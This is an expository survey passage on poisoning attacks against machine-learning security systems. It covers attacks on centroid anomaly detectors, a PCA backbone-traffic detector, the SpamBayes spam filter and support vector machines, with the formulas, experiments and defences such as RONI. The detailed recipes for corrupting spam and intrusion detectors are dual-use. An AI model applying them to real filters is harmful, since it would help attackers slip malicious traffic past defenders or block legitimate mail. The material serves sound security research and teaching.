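A more promising idea is to drop whichever old point lies nearest to the new one, so that the window stays varied. An attacker who sends a stream of similar points would then mostly replace their own. Kloft and Laskov worked out an attack on this rule in a longer journal article, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012). A new point replaces a stored one if it lands in the region closer to that point than to any other stored point. For each such region, the attacker uses a standard optimisation program to find the spot where the replacement would move the detector's centre furthest towards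 the target, then sends a point at the best spot overall.

This strategy is greedy: it maximises the gain from each step without planning ahead, so a better one may exist. In simulations with a window of 100 points and 500 attack steps, it still moved the sphere at a steady rate. With two features, the sphere moved about as slowly as one that never discards old points. With 100 features, it moved even faster than under the averaging rule, because the regions around the stored points are much larger in a space of many dimensions and each replacement moves the sphere further.

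### A ceiling on the attack

All these results still assume that the attacker sends all the new traffic. On a busy network, the attacker's points are mixed with many ordinary ones, and Kloft and Laskov showed that this mixing greatly changes the outcome.

Let ν be the attacker's share of all incoming training points, and consider the averaging rule, under which each new point pulls the centre 1/n of the way towards itself. An attack point sits one radius ahead of the centre and moves it forward by 1/n radii. Clean points are scattered around the original centre. If the sphere has already moved D radii, a clean point pulls it back by D/n on average. The expected change per incoming point is therefore

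(ν − (1 − ν) D) / n

The attacker's push stays the same, while the backward pull grows with every bit of progress. The two balance at

D = ν/(1 − ν)

and the sphere's expected displacement never exceeds that value, however long the attack goes on. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the sphere by about 0.05 radii, one with 20% by 0.25 and one with half the traffic by 1. Random variation around these values shrinks as the window grows. A goal further out than the ceiling stays out of reach even with unlimited effort, so Kloft and Laskov regard this as a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound.

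Rearranging the formula gives D/(1 + D) as the share an attacker needs to reach a goal D radii beyond the edge. The table compares the requirements for a detector that starts with 1,000 clean points. The two columns that count points assume the attacker sends all the new traffic.

| Distance of goal beyond the edge, in radii | Attack points needed if the detector keeps everything | Attack points needed with a window of 1,000 | Share of traffic needed with a window |
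|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 62 | 60 | 5.7% |
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 | 15.3% |
| 1 | 1,720 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 19,100 | 3,000 | 75% |
| 5 | 147,000 | 5,000 | 83% |

An attacker whose share of the traffic is above the threshold still needs time to reach the goal. With a 20% share and a goal 0.18 radii away, the expected displacement reaches the goal after about 1,590 incoming points, of which about 320 are the attacker's.

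The ceiling depends on a steady supply of clean data. Someone who attacks at night, when a site has few visitors, might control a far larger share of the training data than their daily average. The derivation also assumes that the detector accepts every clean point, which stops being true as the attack progresses. As the sphere moves, clean points on the side it is leaving fall outside it. The detector stops training on them, so the pull back towards the clean data weakens.

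Kloft and Laskov therefore analysed a detector with a safety switch. If the share of clean points that it rejects goes above a limit α, it returns to an earlier safe state, and the attack has failed. If the clean data are also spread symmetrically along the direction of the attack, the ceiling becomes

D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

When α = 0, this formula is the same as the old one, and when α is small, it gives an only slightly higher ceiling. At a traffic share of 15%, a limit of 0.5% false alarms raises the ceiling from 0.176 to 0.182 radii.

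The switch would also stop the three-radius attack in the earlier worked example, since false alarms would exceed the limit long before the sphere had moved that far. An operator could hold back a day's data and estimate the false-alarm rate on it before letting the detector train. But someone still has to work out which alarms are false, and an attacker's points may be hard to distinguish from a real change in traffic.

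### A test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tried the attack on real data, which the 2006 analysis had not done. They recorded 145,069 requests to the web server of a Fraunhofer institute in Germany over ten days and drew a sample of 2,950. For the attacker's goals they used 69 examples of 20 known exploits, generated with the security-testing toolkit Metasploit. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained, scaled so that long and short requests were comparable. Nearly 17 million such sequences are possible, but about 250 combinations of them accounted for 99% of the variation in the normal traffic.

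In the first experiment, the attacker sent all the new traffic. The detector trained on 250 normal requests, with its radius set to reject 0.1% of them. Whenever it accepted a new point, it dropped the nearest old one. The detector eventually accepted all 20 exploits. The attacker had to overwrite 2% to 35% of the initial number of training points, or roughly 5 to 88 requests. The sphere moved at a steady rate, as predicted, though about half as fast as under the averaging rule.

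Kloft and Laskov attributed the slower progress to the compromises needed to turn ideal attack points into actual requests. The best point in feature space may not correspond to any byte string, and finding the closest string is computationally very hard in general. They built approximations by joining pieces of normal requests. An attacker could put the result in the body of a type of request that does not need one, where the server would ignore it but the detector would still process it. Such requests can become very long, so an operator might notice them.

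The second experiment measured how much of the traffic an attacker needs. With 1,000 training requests, the exploits lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii beyond the edge of the sphere. According to the formula, an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to reach them. Simulated attacks on the averaging detector agreed closely with this prediction. For the most distant exploit (predicted threshold 15.2%), the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. For the nearest (predicted threshold 5.5%), it failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%.

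The exponential bound from 2006 gives strong protection against an attacker whose goal is three radii away, but the real exploits were less than a fifth of a radius outside the sphere, where the exponential curve is almost a straight line. As the first two rows of the table show, the attacker would need only a few more points against a detector that keeps all its past data than against one that discards old data. Most of the protection on this data comes from the attacker's limited share of the traffic. Kloft and Laskov expected that producing 15% of all requests on a popular site would be prohibitively expensive, but on a small company's server that share might amount to a few hundred requests a day.

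The experiments cover one web server, one set of features and exploits from one toolkit. If the features separated exploits more clearly from normal requests, the attacker would have to drag the detector further, which would make every version of the attack harder.

### Poisoning a network-wide traffic detector

The sphere gives exact formulas, but many detectors use a more complicated model of normal data. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) poisoned a detector that monitors a whole backbone network, the high-capacity links that carry traffic between cities. Traffic on these links tends to rise and fall together, so a few patterns account for most of it. The detector finds those patterns with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, and flags traffic that doesn't fit them. It would normally flag a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods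 a route with junk traffic.

The attacker prepares for the flood by sending smaller, varying amounts of junk traffic, called chaff, along the same route while the detector collects training data. PCA finds the directions in which traffic varies most. With enough chaff, variation along that route becomes part of the normal pattern, and the detector does not flag the later flood. As with the sphere, the attacker shifts the model of normal traffic in one chosen direction, which makes this a targeted integrity attack.

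The group had published its first results in 2008, using data from Abilene, a 12-node backbone network in the United States. After training on clean data, the detector missed about 4% of floods. Chaff that added an average of 4% to the traffic on the links along the route doubled the miss rate, and chaff that added 10% raised it to 24%. The attacker in these tests could see how much traffic was entering the network at the start of the route, and added more chaff when traffic was heavier. Chaff sent without that information worked less well.

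An attacker with more time can begin with very little chaff and increase it by a constant factor every week, a schedule the group called "Boiling Frog". In the best attack on the sphere, the running total also grows by a constant factor each round. The detector retrains weekly and rejects some of the chaff as abnormal, but each week's chaff makes the next week's slightly larger amount look more normal. Nelson compared weekly growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. At 5% and 15%, the share of missed floods rose significantly within a few weeks. The slower schedules took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice.

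## Poisoning a spam filter

The attacks on the sphere and the backbone network got harmful traffic accepted as normal, but the Berkeley group also tried to train a spam filter to block its owner's legitimate mail. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. BogoFilter, the Thunderbird email program and part of SpamAssassin used the same learning method.

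A spammer might want the filter to block legitimate mail, because users who keep finding real messages in the spam folder may turn the filter off or at least look through the spam for them. A company competing for a contract might want the filter to block only a rival's bid.

The attacker in these experiments can send emails that the filter will later train on. The attacker writes the body of each email but does not choose the headers, and the filter always trains on the emails as spam. Unlike many poisoning attacks, this one does not need false labels, so it works even if a user carefully labels every message by hand.

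### How SpamBayes scores an email

SpamBayes splits each email into tokens, mostly words, and records only whether a token occurs, not how often. For each word w it compares how common the word is in spam and in legitimate mail:

P(w) = (share of spam containing w) / (share of spam containing w + share of legitimate mail containing w)

A word that has occurred only once, in a spam email, would get the maximum score of 1 on very little evidence. SpamBayes therefore pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral ½. With the default settings, a word that occurs in N(w) training emails gets the score

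f(w) = (½ + N(w) P(w)) / (1 + N(w))

To judge a new email, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from ½ and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores by Fisher's method, a standard way to merge the results of several independent statistical tests:

S = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln f(w))

H = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln(1 − f(w)))

I = (1 + S − H) / 2

F is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, where n is the number of words used. S is close to 1 when the words point to spam, and H is close to 1 when they point to legitimate mail. The filter labels the email legitimate if I is at most 0.15, spam if I is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. Nelson and colleagues counted a legitimate email marked "unsure" as nearly as bad as one marked spam, because the user has to search for the email in both cases.

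### What a dictionary does to the scores

In the dictionary attack, every attack email contains a huge list of ordinary words. Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and the attacker adds 101 emails that all contain the same list. The formulas above give these changes for four words on it:

| Legitimate emails with the word | Spam emails with the word | Score before | Score after |
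|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The attack barely changes how the filter scores a common word, because a hundred more appearances in spam count for little against a thousand in legitimate mail. It turns a rare word from a sign of legitimate mail into a sign of spam. But a rare word is less likely to appear in the next email, so an attacker who has to keep the list short must weigh how much each word's score will change against how likely the word is to appear.

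A legitimate email in which ten words count, each with a score of 0.1, has an overall score I of about 0.0004. If the attack raises the scores of five of those words to 0.83, I rises to 0.33 and the filter labels the email "unsure". If it raises eight, I rises to 0.91 and the email goes to the spam folder.

### Why more words do not weaken the attack

Nelson and colleagues argued that the attacker should include as many words as possible. For a fixed number of attack emails, adding a word to them changes only that word's score, and raising one word's score never lowers the overall score I. An extra word therefore helps the attacker if it appears in the victim's future mail and otherwise has no effect. An attacker who knows nothing about that mail should include every possible word, which a dictionary approximates in practice.

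The second step follows from the formula for S. If Q is the product of the word scores and L = −ln Q, then

S = Q (1 + L + L²/2! + … + L^(n−1)/(n−1)!)

Differentiating S with respect to Q cancels every term except L^(n−1)/(n−1)!, which is never negative. S therefore rises with Q, and Q rises with each word's score. By the same reasoning, H falls as each word's score rises, so I rises.

In his dissertation, Nelson found two exceptions. One arises because SpamBayes ignores words with scores near ½. Suppose an email has two words that count, with scores of 0.01 and 0.39, which gives I = 0.06. If an attack raises the second score to 0.41, the filter drops that word, and I falls to 0.01. The proof is therefore exact only for a simplified filter that counts every word.

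The other exception occurs only when spam far outnumbers legitimate mail. SpamBayes treats the two as equally likely however many of each it has seen, so a few more sightings of a word in spam then hardly raise P(w). The larger count also weakens the pull towards ½, and the word's score can fall. With one attack email, this requires more than seven times as much spam as legitimate mail, and with 101 attack emails, more than 300 times as much. None of the experiments had an imbalance close to this.

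### The experiment

The emails came from the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a public collection of 39,399 legitimate and 52,790 spam messages built around the mail of the energy company Enron. Nelson and colleagues drew inboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. For ten-fold cross-validation, they split the messages into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set.

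They took attack words from two sources: the 98,568 words of the Aspell English dictionary, and the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings to Usenet, an internet discussion system. They also simulated an attack with every possible word. Nelson later added a shorter Usenet list and gave the error rates after 101 attack emails, about 1% of the enlarged training set:

| Words in each attack email | Legitimate mail misclassified |
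|---|---|
| Every possible word (simulated) | 96% |
| 90,000 most frequent Usenet words | 37% |
| 25,000 most frequent Usenet words | 19% |
| Aspell dictionary, 98,568 words | 18% |

The Usenet list did twice as much damage as the longer Aspell list because it was closer to how people write emails, including slang and common misspellings. About 26,600 of its words occur in the TREC emails, compared with about 16,100 of Aspell's. A shorter version of the Usenet list did as much damage as the Aspell list with a quarter as many words. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, varied the size of the inbox and the proportion of spam, and found that neither made much difference.

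The group concluded that most users would gain nothing from the filter after 101 attack emails. That is a judgement about how many errors users will tolerate, since the filter still handled most legitimate mail correctly even under the Usenet attack. But people rarely check their spam folders, so a filter that hides one real message in ten is arguably worse than none.

The attacker also has to send more text than the figure of 1% suggests. Nelson and colleagues pointed out that 204 Usenet attack emails, or 2% of the messages, contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original data set. The attacker had therefore written about 86% of the training data, measured in tokens.

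Emails of this size are easy to spot. Fewer than 1% of the legitimate TREC messages had more than 5,000 tokens, though the collection's editors had removed many attachments. When the paper came out, Mason (2008) posted *interesting paper* to the SpamBayes mailing list, suggesting a limit on the number of tokens the filter learns from each message.

Nelson replied to this kind of proposal that an attacker could split the dictionary across several emails. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, each copy of the Usenet list would take 18 emails, and 101 copies would take 1,818, or about 15% of the enlarged training set. The attack would be only slightly weaker per word, with the second word in the earlier table rising to 0.79 instead of 0.83. So a size limit makes the attacker send many more messages but doesn't stop the attack.

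### Blocking one expected email

An attacker who knows roughly what a particular email will contain can use a focused attack, sending emails that contain only words likely to appear in the target, such as the names of a rival bidder's products and staff. The attacker doesn't need to include a whole dictionary, so these emails can be as short as normal mail.

Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and simulated an attacker who guesses each word of the target correctly with a fixed probability. They added 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter changed its label for 60% of the targets. The spam scores of the guessed words rose. The scores of the other words fell, but by much less, because each attack email added to the total amount of spam without adding to those words' counts.

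The number of emails needed depends heavily on the set-up. In the 2008 experiment, 100 attack emails blocked 32% of the targets when the attacker had a 50% chance of guessing each word. Nelson reran the attack on inboxes of 10,000 messages, using only targets with more than 100 tokens and giving the attacker exactly half of each target's words. With 101 attack emails, the filter misclassified over 90% of the targets. He considered the second design more accurate, but it leaves out short emails.

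### Rejecting emails that do harm

The 2008 paper also proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which tests each email before the filter learns from it. The defender trains one filter on 20 trusted emails and another on the same 20 plus the email being tested, then compares their accuracy on 50 other emails. The defender repeats this with five random samples and rejects the email if accuracy drops too far on average. The tiny training set makes the test sensitive, because one bad email among 21 does much more harm than one among 10,000.

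Every dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. The most harmful of 120 ordinary spam emails reduced this number by 4.4. A threshold between the two figures therefore rejects every dictionary email and none of the ordinary spam.

In a larger test in 2010, Barreno and colleagues used training and test sets of 100 messages each and based the threshold on the effect of known good emails. RONI again caught every dictionary email, but it also rejected 2.8% of legitimate mail and 3.1% of ordinary spam from the training data. A filter trained on the remaining messages recognised 95% of legitimate mail, down from 97%, and 87% of spam, up from 80%. Without the defence, the filter correctly labelled only 47% of legitimate mail when a Usenet attack made up 1% of an inbox of about 1,000 messages.

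The testing made training about a hundred times slower, though the group had not tried to optimise it. The defence might also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam if they look more like legitimate mail than like the spam the filter was trained on.

RONI mostly fails against the focused attack because a focused email is meant to affect the filtering of one future message, and the test set probably contains nothing like it. Dictionary emails are easier to catch because they damage the scores of words in all sorts of messages, so the harm appears in almost any test set. Barreno and colleagues found that RONI removed only 7% of the focused attack emails when the attacker had guessed 10% of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. Even when the attacker knew every word, only 21% of the targets reached the inbox.

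Nelson and colleagues also tried leaving the attack emails in the training data and changing the filter's thresholds. The dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam might still score higher than legitimate mail even if the fixed thresholds of 0.15 and 0.9 no longer separate them well. They trained the filter on half the data and used the other half to choose new thresholds. The filter then never marked legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when the attack emails made up only 1% of the inbox.

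### Attempts outside the laboratory

There is little public evidence that anyone has used the dictionary attack outside research. Mason, the creator of SpamAssassin, noted that researchers had described a very similar attack in 2004 and that he had not seen spammers use it in the four years since. Nelson reproduced four emails, dated from 2006 to 2010, that consisted of strings of unrelated words, and at least one advertised nothing. He thought they might be attacks on his colleagues' filters, but he acknowledged that nobody had seen such messages in the numbers needed to poison Gmail, Hotmail or Yahoo Mail.

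According to *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), a blog post by a Google researcher, some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google counted at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. These attackers wanted spam let through, so in the Berkeley group's terms they were attempting an integrity attack. Unlike the SpamBayes attacks, these attempts used false labels.

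Nelson had tested a related attack on SpamBayes, in which the attacker sends harmless-looking text under the same headers as a planned spam campaign and hopes that users will mark it as legitimate. When these attack emails made up 1% of the training set, the share of the campaign's emails that escaped the spam label rose from about 10% to more than 80%. But SpamBayes learns from one user or organisation, so this result is weak evidence about a service with Gmail's volume of mail and other layers of filtering.

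Bursztein does not report how many false reports the spammers sent or whether any of the four attempts changed what Gmail let through. He recommends limiting how much any one user can contribute to the training data, comparing each new model with the previous one on the same traffic, and requiring each new model to pass a fixed set of known cases before release. This last check resembles RONI applied to a whole model, and would have the same difficulty with an attack on a single unexpected message.

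He also describes people abusing feedback systems to get legitimate content penalised, which is closer to the dictionary attack. His main example is a 2017 campaign to lower the app store ranking of CNN's app with thousands of one-star reviews, but he does not say that a trained classifier was involved. None of these accounts measures damage to a deployed filter, and the most detailed one comes from the company that runs the filter, which has reason not to publish the filter's weaknesses.

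## Raising the test error of a support vector machine by gradient ascent

SpamBayes scores each word separately, so Nelson and colleagues could work out the best attack email by reasoning alone. That doesn't work for a support vector machine, where the weight of each training example depends on all the others. According to the University of Liechtenstein, where Laskov later became a professor, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov were working together in Tübingen in 2011 when they wondered whether manipulated data could also defeat mainstream algorithms, which are much more complex than those attacked until then. Their paper answering this question won the 2022 Test of Time Award from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), given to the paper with the greatest impact in the ten years since its presentation.

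### What the attacker maximises

The attacker adds one point, x_c, to the training data with a false label, y_c. The label stays fixed, but the attacker can change the point's features. Biggio and colleagues call the class named by the label the attacking class and the other the attacked class. If the attacker labels an image of a 7 as a 1, for example, the 1s are the attacking class.

The attacker looks for the position of x_c that maximises the total hinge loss on the validation set:

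L(x_c) = Σ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ))

Here f is the SVM trained on the clean data plus the attack point, so the attacker has to train an SVM to find L for each position. In two dimensions the attacker can try every position on a grid, but when the attack point is an image with 784 pixels, there are far too many positions to try. The attacker therefore uses gradient ascent, starting somewhere and repeatedly taking a small step in the direction in which L rises fastest.

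Small uphill steps are sure to reach the highest point only if the surface has a single peak. This problem is not convex, which means its surface is not simple enough to guarantee that. Moving the attack point changes a validation point's score directly, through the similarity between the two, and indirectly, because retraining changes the weights of the other points. These effects multiply and partly cancel, so L can rise and fall several times along a straight line. Gradient ascent may therefore stop at a local peak much lower than the highest one.

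### Three kinds of training point

To find the uphill direction, the attacker has to know how the trained SVM changes when the attack point moves. The SVM's score for an input x is

f(x) = Σ αⱼ yⱼ K(xⱼ, x) + b

where K is the kernel and αⱼ, the multiplier of training point j, lies between 0 and C. Let gᵢ = yᵢ f(xᵢ) − 1. This is positive if point i lies beyond the margin on its own side, zero if it lies on the edge, and negative if it lies inside the margin or on the wrong side. Training sorts the points into three sets:

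| Set | Multiplier | gᵢ | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin points | between 0 and C | 0 | on the edge of the margin |
| Error points | C | negative | inside the margin or on the wrong side |
| Reserve points | 0 | positive | beyond the margin on their own side |

The multipliers of the two classes must also have equal sums, so that Σ αⱼ yⱼ = 0. Multipliers and a constant b solve the SVM's training problem if and only if they satisfy all these conditions, which are called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions.

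### How the SVM responds to a small move

Gert Cauwenberghs and Tomaso Poggio showed in 2001 how to update an SVM for a new training point without retraining it from scratch. Biggio and colleagues used the same idea to predict how the solution changes as the attack point moves.

If the move is small enough, every training point stays in its set. The error points keep the multiplier C and the reserve points keep 0, so only the multipliers of the margin points and the constant b can change. They must change in such a way that gᵢ stays at zero for every margin point and the classes stay balanced. Let a prime mark the rate of change as one feature of the attack point increases, and let Qᵢⱼ = yᵢ yⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ). Differentiating the KKT conditions gives

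Σ Qᵢⱼ α′ⱼ + yᵢ b′ + Q′_ic α_c = 0  for each margin point i

Σ yⱼ α′ⱼ = 0

where both sums run over the margin points. With m margin points, these are m + 1 linear equations in m + 1 unknowns, which a computer solves easily. The coefficients of the unknowns do not depend on which feature is changing, so the attacker can invert one matrix and use it for all 784 pixels.

The same differentiation for a validation point k gives

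g′ₖ = Σ Qₖⱼ α′ⱼ + yₖ b′ + Q′_kc α_c

The gradient of L is minus the sum of g′ₖ over the validation points that have a positive hinge loss. The final formula in the 2012 paper omits the minus sign, so code that implements the formula as printed will move the attack point in the direction that lowers L.

Every term of the gradient is proportional to α_c, the attack point's multiplier. If the attack point becomes a reserve point, α_c and the gradient are both zero, so the point stops moving. The derivation treats α_c as constant, which is exact when the attack point is an error point, with α_c = C. A mislabelled point deep inside the other class is normally an error point.

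### A worked example

A training set of three points is enough to show all this. Suppose there is a negative point at (−1, 0) and positive points at (1, 0) and (0.5, 0). The SVM is linear, with C = 1. The attacker copies the point at (0.5, 0), labels the copy negative and moves it to a height q, so that it lies at (0.5, q). The KKT conditions then give

f(x) = x₁ − q x₂

for any q between −1.22 and 1.22. The points at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) are margin points, and the other two are error points. At q = 0 the boundary is vertical, and it tilts as the attack point moves up or down. Moving the attack point slightly sideways has no effect, because the multipliers of the two margin points change by just enough to cancel it.

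Let the validation set consist of positive points at (0.8, 1) and (0.8, −0.5) and a negative point at (−0.8, −1).

| Height q of the attack point | Validation hinge loss | Validation points misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| −1.22 | 0.81 | 0 of 3 |
| −0.2 | 0.30 | 0 of 3 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 of 3 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 2 of 3 |
| 1.22 | 2.85 | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0 of 3 |

Along this line, the loss has a peak at −1.22 and a much higher one at 1.22. An attacker who starts at 0 reaches the higher peak, but an attacker who starts at −0.5 reaches the lower peak and causes no misclassifications.

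The peaks occur where the membership of the three sets changes. At a height of q = 1.22, the attack point reaches the edge of the margin and changes from an error point to a margin point. Its multiplier then falls as it moves further away, and the boundary tilts back. The gradient before the peak does not reflect this change. At q = 1.2, the loss is 2.8 and rises by 2 for each unit of height, so a step of 0.8 should bring it to 4.4, but the actual loss at q = 2 is 1.9.

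### The algorithm

Biggio and colleagues therefore use small steps of a fixed length. The usual alternative, a line search, tries several step lengths and keeps the best, but they considered it too expensive because updating the SVM after a large step can take a lot of computation. The whole attack goes as follows:

1. Train an SVM on the clean data.
2. Copy any training point of the attacked class and flip its label.
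3. Update the SVM to include the attack point in its current position.
4. Solve the linear equations, compute the gradient and move the attack point a fixed distance in that direction.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the validation loss hardly changes.

Step 3 restores the exact solution every time, so errors in the predicted response don't build up. The starting point should lie well inside the region where its label is wrong, because otherwise the attack point may become a reserve point during the ascent. The starting point needn't be a copy of a real example.

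### Kernels and the need for a bound

The attack point's features enter the equations only through the kernel. To attack an SVM with a different kernel, the attacker only has to replace its gradient:

| Kernel | K(xᵢ, x_c) | Gradient with respect to x_c |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | xᵢ · x_c | xᵢ |
| Polynomial | (xᵢ · x_c + R)^d | d (xᵢ · x_c + R)^(d−1) xᵢ |
| RBF | exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x_c‖²/2) | γ K(xᵢ, x_c) (xᵢ − x_c) |

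All three gradients are taken with respect to the original features, such as pixels. Earlier attacks on nonlinear kernels, including Kloft and Laskov's, found the best point in the kernel's feature space, and the attacker then had to look for a real input that matched it. Gradient ascent on the original features avoids that search.

The linear kernel's gradient does not fade with distance, so the attack may push the point outwards indefinitely. A point labelled negative that lies very far out on the positive side has an enormous hinge loss unless the boundary turns or the weights shrink. Beyond some distance, that loss exceeds the combined loss of misclassifying clean points, so training no longer produces the correct boundary. A single point can therefore ruin a linear SVM if its position is unlimited, just as it can ruin the nearest-mean classifier. Biggio and colleagues stop the attack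 when the point has moved too far from the training data. The later chapter *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* sets an explicit lower and upper bound on each feature and returns any point that crosses a bound to the edge of the permitted region.

The RBF kernel needs no such limit because its value and gradient approach zero as the attack point moves away from the data. A distant point therefore has almost no effect on how the SVM classifies ordinary inputs.

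### Results on artificial data

Biggio and colleagues first experimented with points in a plane, so that they could check the result of the ascent against a map of the whole error surface. They drew 25 training points and 500 validation points for each class from normal distributions centred at (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), with a variance of 0.6 in every direction. They set C to 1 and attacked a linear SVM and an RBF SVM, starting each attack from a random positive point relabelled as negative. To make the map, they trained a new SVM for each position of the attack point in a square from −5 to 5 on both axes.

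With the linear kernel, Biggio et al. (2012) kept the attack point within a square from −4 to 4, and the ascent ended at a corner. With the RBF kernel, it stopped at a good local maximum of the hinge loss, which also happened to have the highest classification error on the map. The method does not guarantee this result, and two dimensions are an easy test for a method intended for hundreds of dimensions.

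### Results on handwritten digits

The second experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, with brightness scaled between 0 and 1. The task was to tell two digits apart, either 7 and 1, 9 and 8, or 4 and 0. The SVM was linear, with C = 1 and only 100 training images, so one attack image made up about 1% of the training data.

In the runs shown in the paper, a single attack image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The ascent starts from a real image with a flipped label, so the error before the first step is what a random label flip would cause. The final error was considerably higher, which means most of the increase came from the changes to the pixels.

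These changes made each image look more like its false label. The lower part of the 7 straightened and began to resemble a 1, the lower part of the 9 became rounder, like that of an 8, and a ring of noise around the 4 made it look a little like a 0. The resulting images are blurred but still resemble digits that a person might confuse.

Only the 2014 chapter reports that the researchers ran each of these attacks from five starting points and kept the best result. A real attacker could do the same, since another run takes only computing time, but the 15–20% figure describes the best of five runs rather than an average one.

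The averages come from another test, in which the researchers added several attack images one after another, all with the same label. They repeated the test with many random choices of training and validation images, without restarts. The error rose steadily as they added attack images, reaching 15–20% when these made up 4–6% of the training data. With about 100 training images, that is four to six attack images instead of one.

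Results also varied widely from run to run, which Biggio and colleagues attributed to the small training and validation sets. Other parts of the set-up also made the attack easier. With 784 features and only 100 examples, the clean data leave the boundary free to turn in many directions, so one unusual image can shift it a lot. The researchers did not test other values of C on the digits, although a smaller C would have limited the attack image's weight. MNIST contains roughly 12,000 training images for each pair of digits, and later studies tested poisoning on much larger training sets.

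### Limits of the method

Biggio and colleagues called their method "arguably a crude algorithmic procedure" and listed several limits, including that the attacker must control labels and turn computed features back into real objects.

The method also optimises attack points one at a time. It chooses each point as the best addition to the current data, so it could miss pairs of points that have little effect separately but a large effect together. An attacker could move all the points at once, but would still have to choose which training points to copy at the start, and the number of possible combinations is huge.

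The 2014 chapter suggests a possible weakness in SVMs. The hinge loss of a mislabelled point has no upper limit, so training may shift the boundary a long way to reduce it. A bounded loss, such as the ramp loss, levels off beyond a certain distance and so limits the influence of any single point. But training with a bounded loss is not a convex problem, so it may end in a poor solution.

### Attacks that only flip labels

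The gradient attack changes a point's features and keeps its label, but some attackers can change only labels. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2015) gives the example of a spam filter that learns from its users' reports. Anyone with an account can report mail falsely. PDFRate, an online tool for detecting malicious PDF files, is another possible target, because such systems may ask users to check their decisions.

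The attacker can flip a limited number of labels and wants the SVM trained on the altered data to make as many errors as possible. A label is either flipped or not, so there is no gradient to follow, and there are too many combinations to try them all. Han Xiao, Huang Xiao and Claudia Eckert tried to find the best 20 flips among 300 examples, which meant checking more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, and gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation.

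Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had proposed a shortcut in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011). Their attack generates many candidate sets of label flips and keeps the one that causes the most errors. It is more likely to flip reserve points, which the SVM classifies confidently. With a false label, such a point is likely to become an error or margin point and pull the boundary towards itself. The attack also draws a random boundary for each candidate set and is more likely to choose flips that agree with it. The false labels in the two classes then together rotate the SVM's boundary, whereas scattered flips might cancel each other out.

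Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, replaced this guesswork with an optimisation method called ALFA. It looks for labels that the original SVM fits badly but a new SVM could fit well. For example, if the original SVM gives a positive example a score of 2, the hinge loss with a negative label is 3. If a new SVM would give the example a score of −1, that loss falls to 0, so ALFA favours flipping the label. An SVM trained on such labels will probably fit the true ones badly.

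ALFA includes every training example twice, once with each label, and gives each copy a weight between 0 and 1. The two weights for an example add up to 1. The method then alternates between two easier problems:

1. Keep the weights fixed and train an SVM on the weighted examples.
2. Keep the SVM fixed and choose the weights that most reduce the difference between the new SVM's loss and the original SVM's loss, without exceeding the budget for flips.

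Neither step can make the objective worse. The weights usually settle after 5 to 10 rounds, and the attacker then flips the labels with the largest weights on their false copies. For 300 examples this took about three seconds. ALFA may not find the best possible set of flips, because it solves a simplified problem and rounds the result.

### How many flips it takes

In a test on artificial data, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert flipped 20 of 100 labels. The error of an RBF SVM rose from 3.2% to 32.4% when the true boundary was a straight line and from 5.1% to 40.8% when it was a parabola. Flipping 20 labels at random hardly changed the error.

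They then used ten public data sets and measured how many labels each strategy had to flip before the error reached 50%, which is no better than guessing. Besides random flips, they compared ALFA with flipping the examples nearest to the boundary first, as a careless labeller might, and with flipping the furthest ones first. With 200 training examples, the averages over the ten data sets are:

| Strategy | Labels flipped, linear SVM | Labels flipped, RBF SVM |
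|---|---|---|
| Random | 41.6% | 26.9% |
| Nearest first | 70.8% | 62.9% |
| Furthest first | 27.5% | 17.2% |
| ALFA | 27.3% | 11.0% |

Against the RBF SVM, ALFA needed the fewest flips on all ten data sets. Against the linear SVM, it was no better overall than flipping the furthest examples, needing fewer flips on five data sets, more on four and the same number on one. So the optimisation is worthwhile only for curved boundaries, where it is harder to guess which labels matter.

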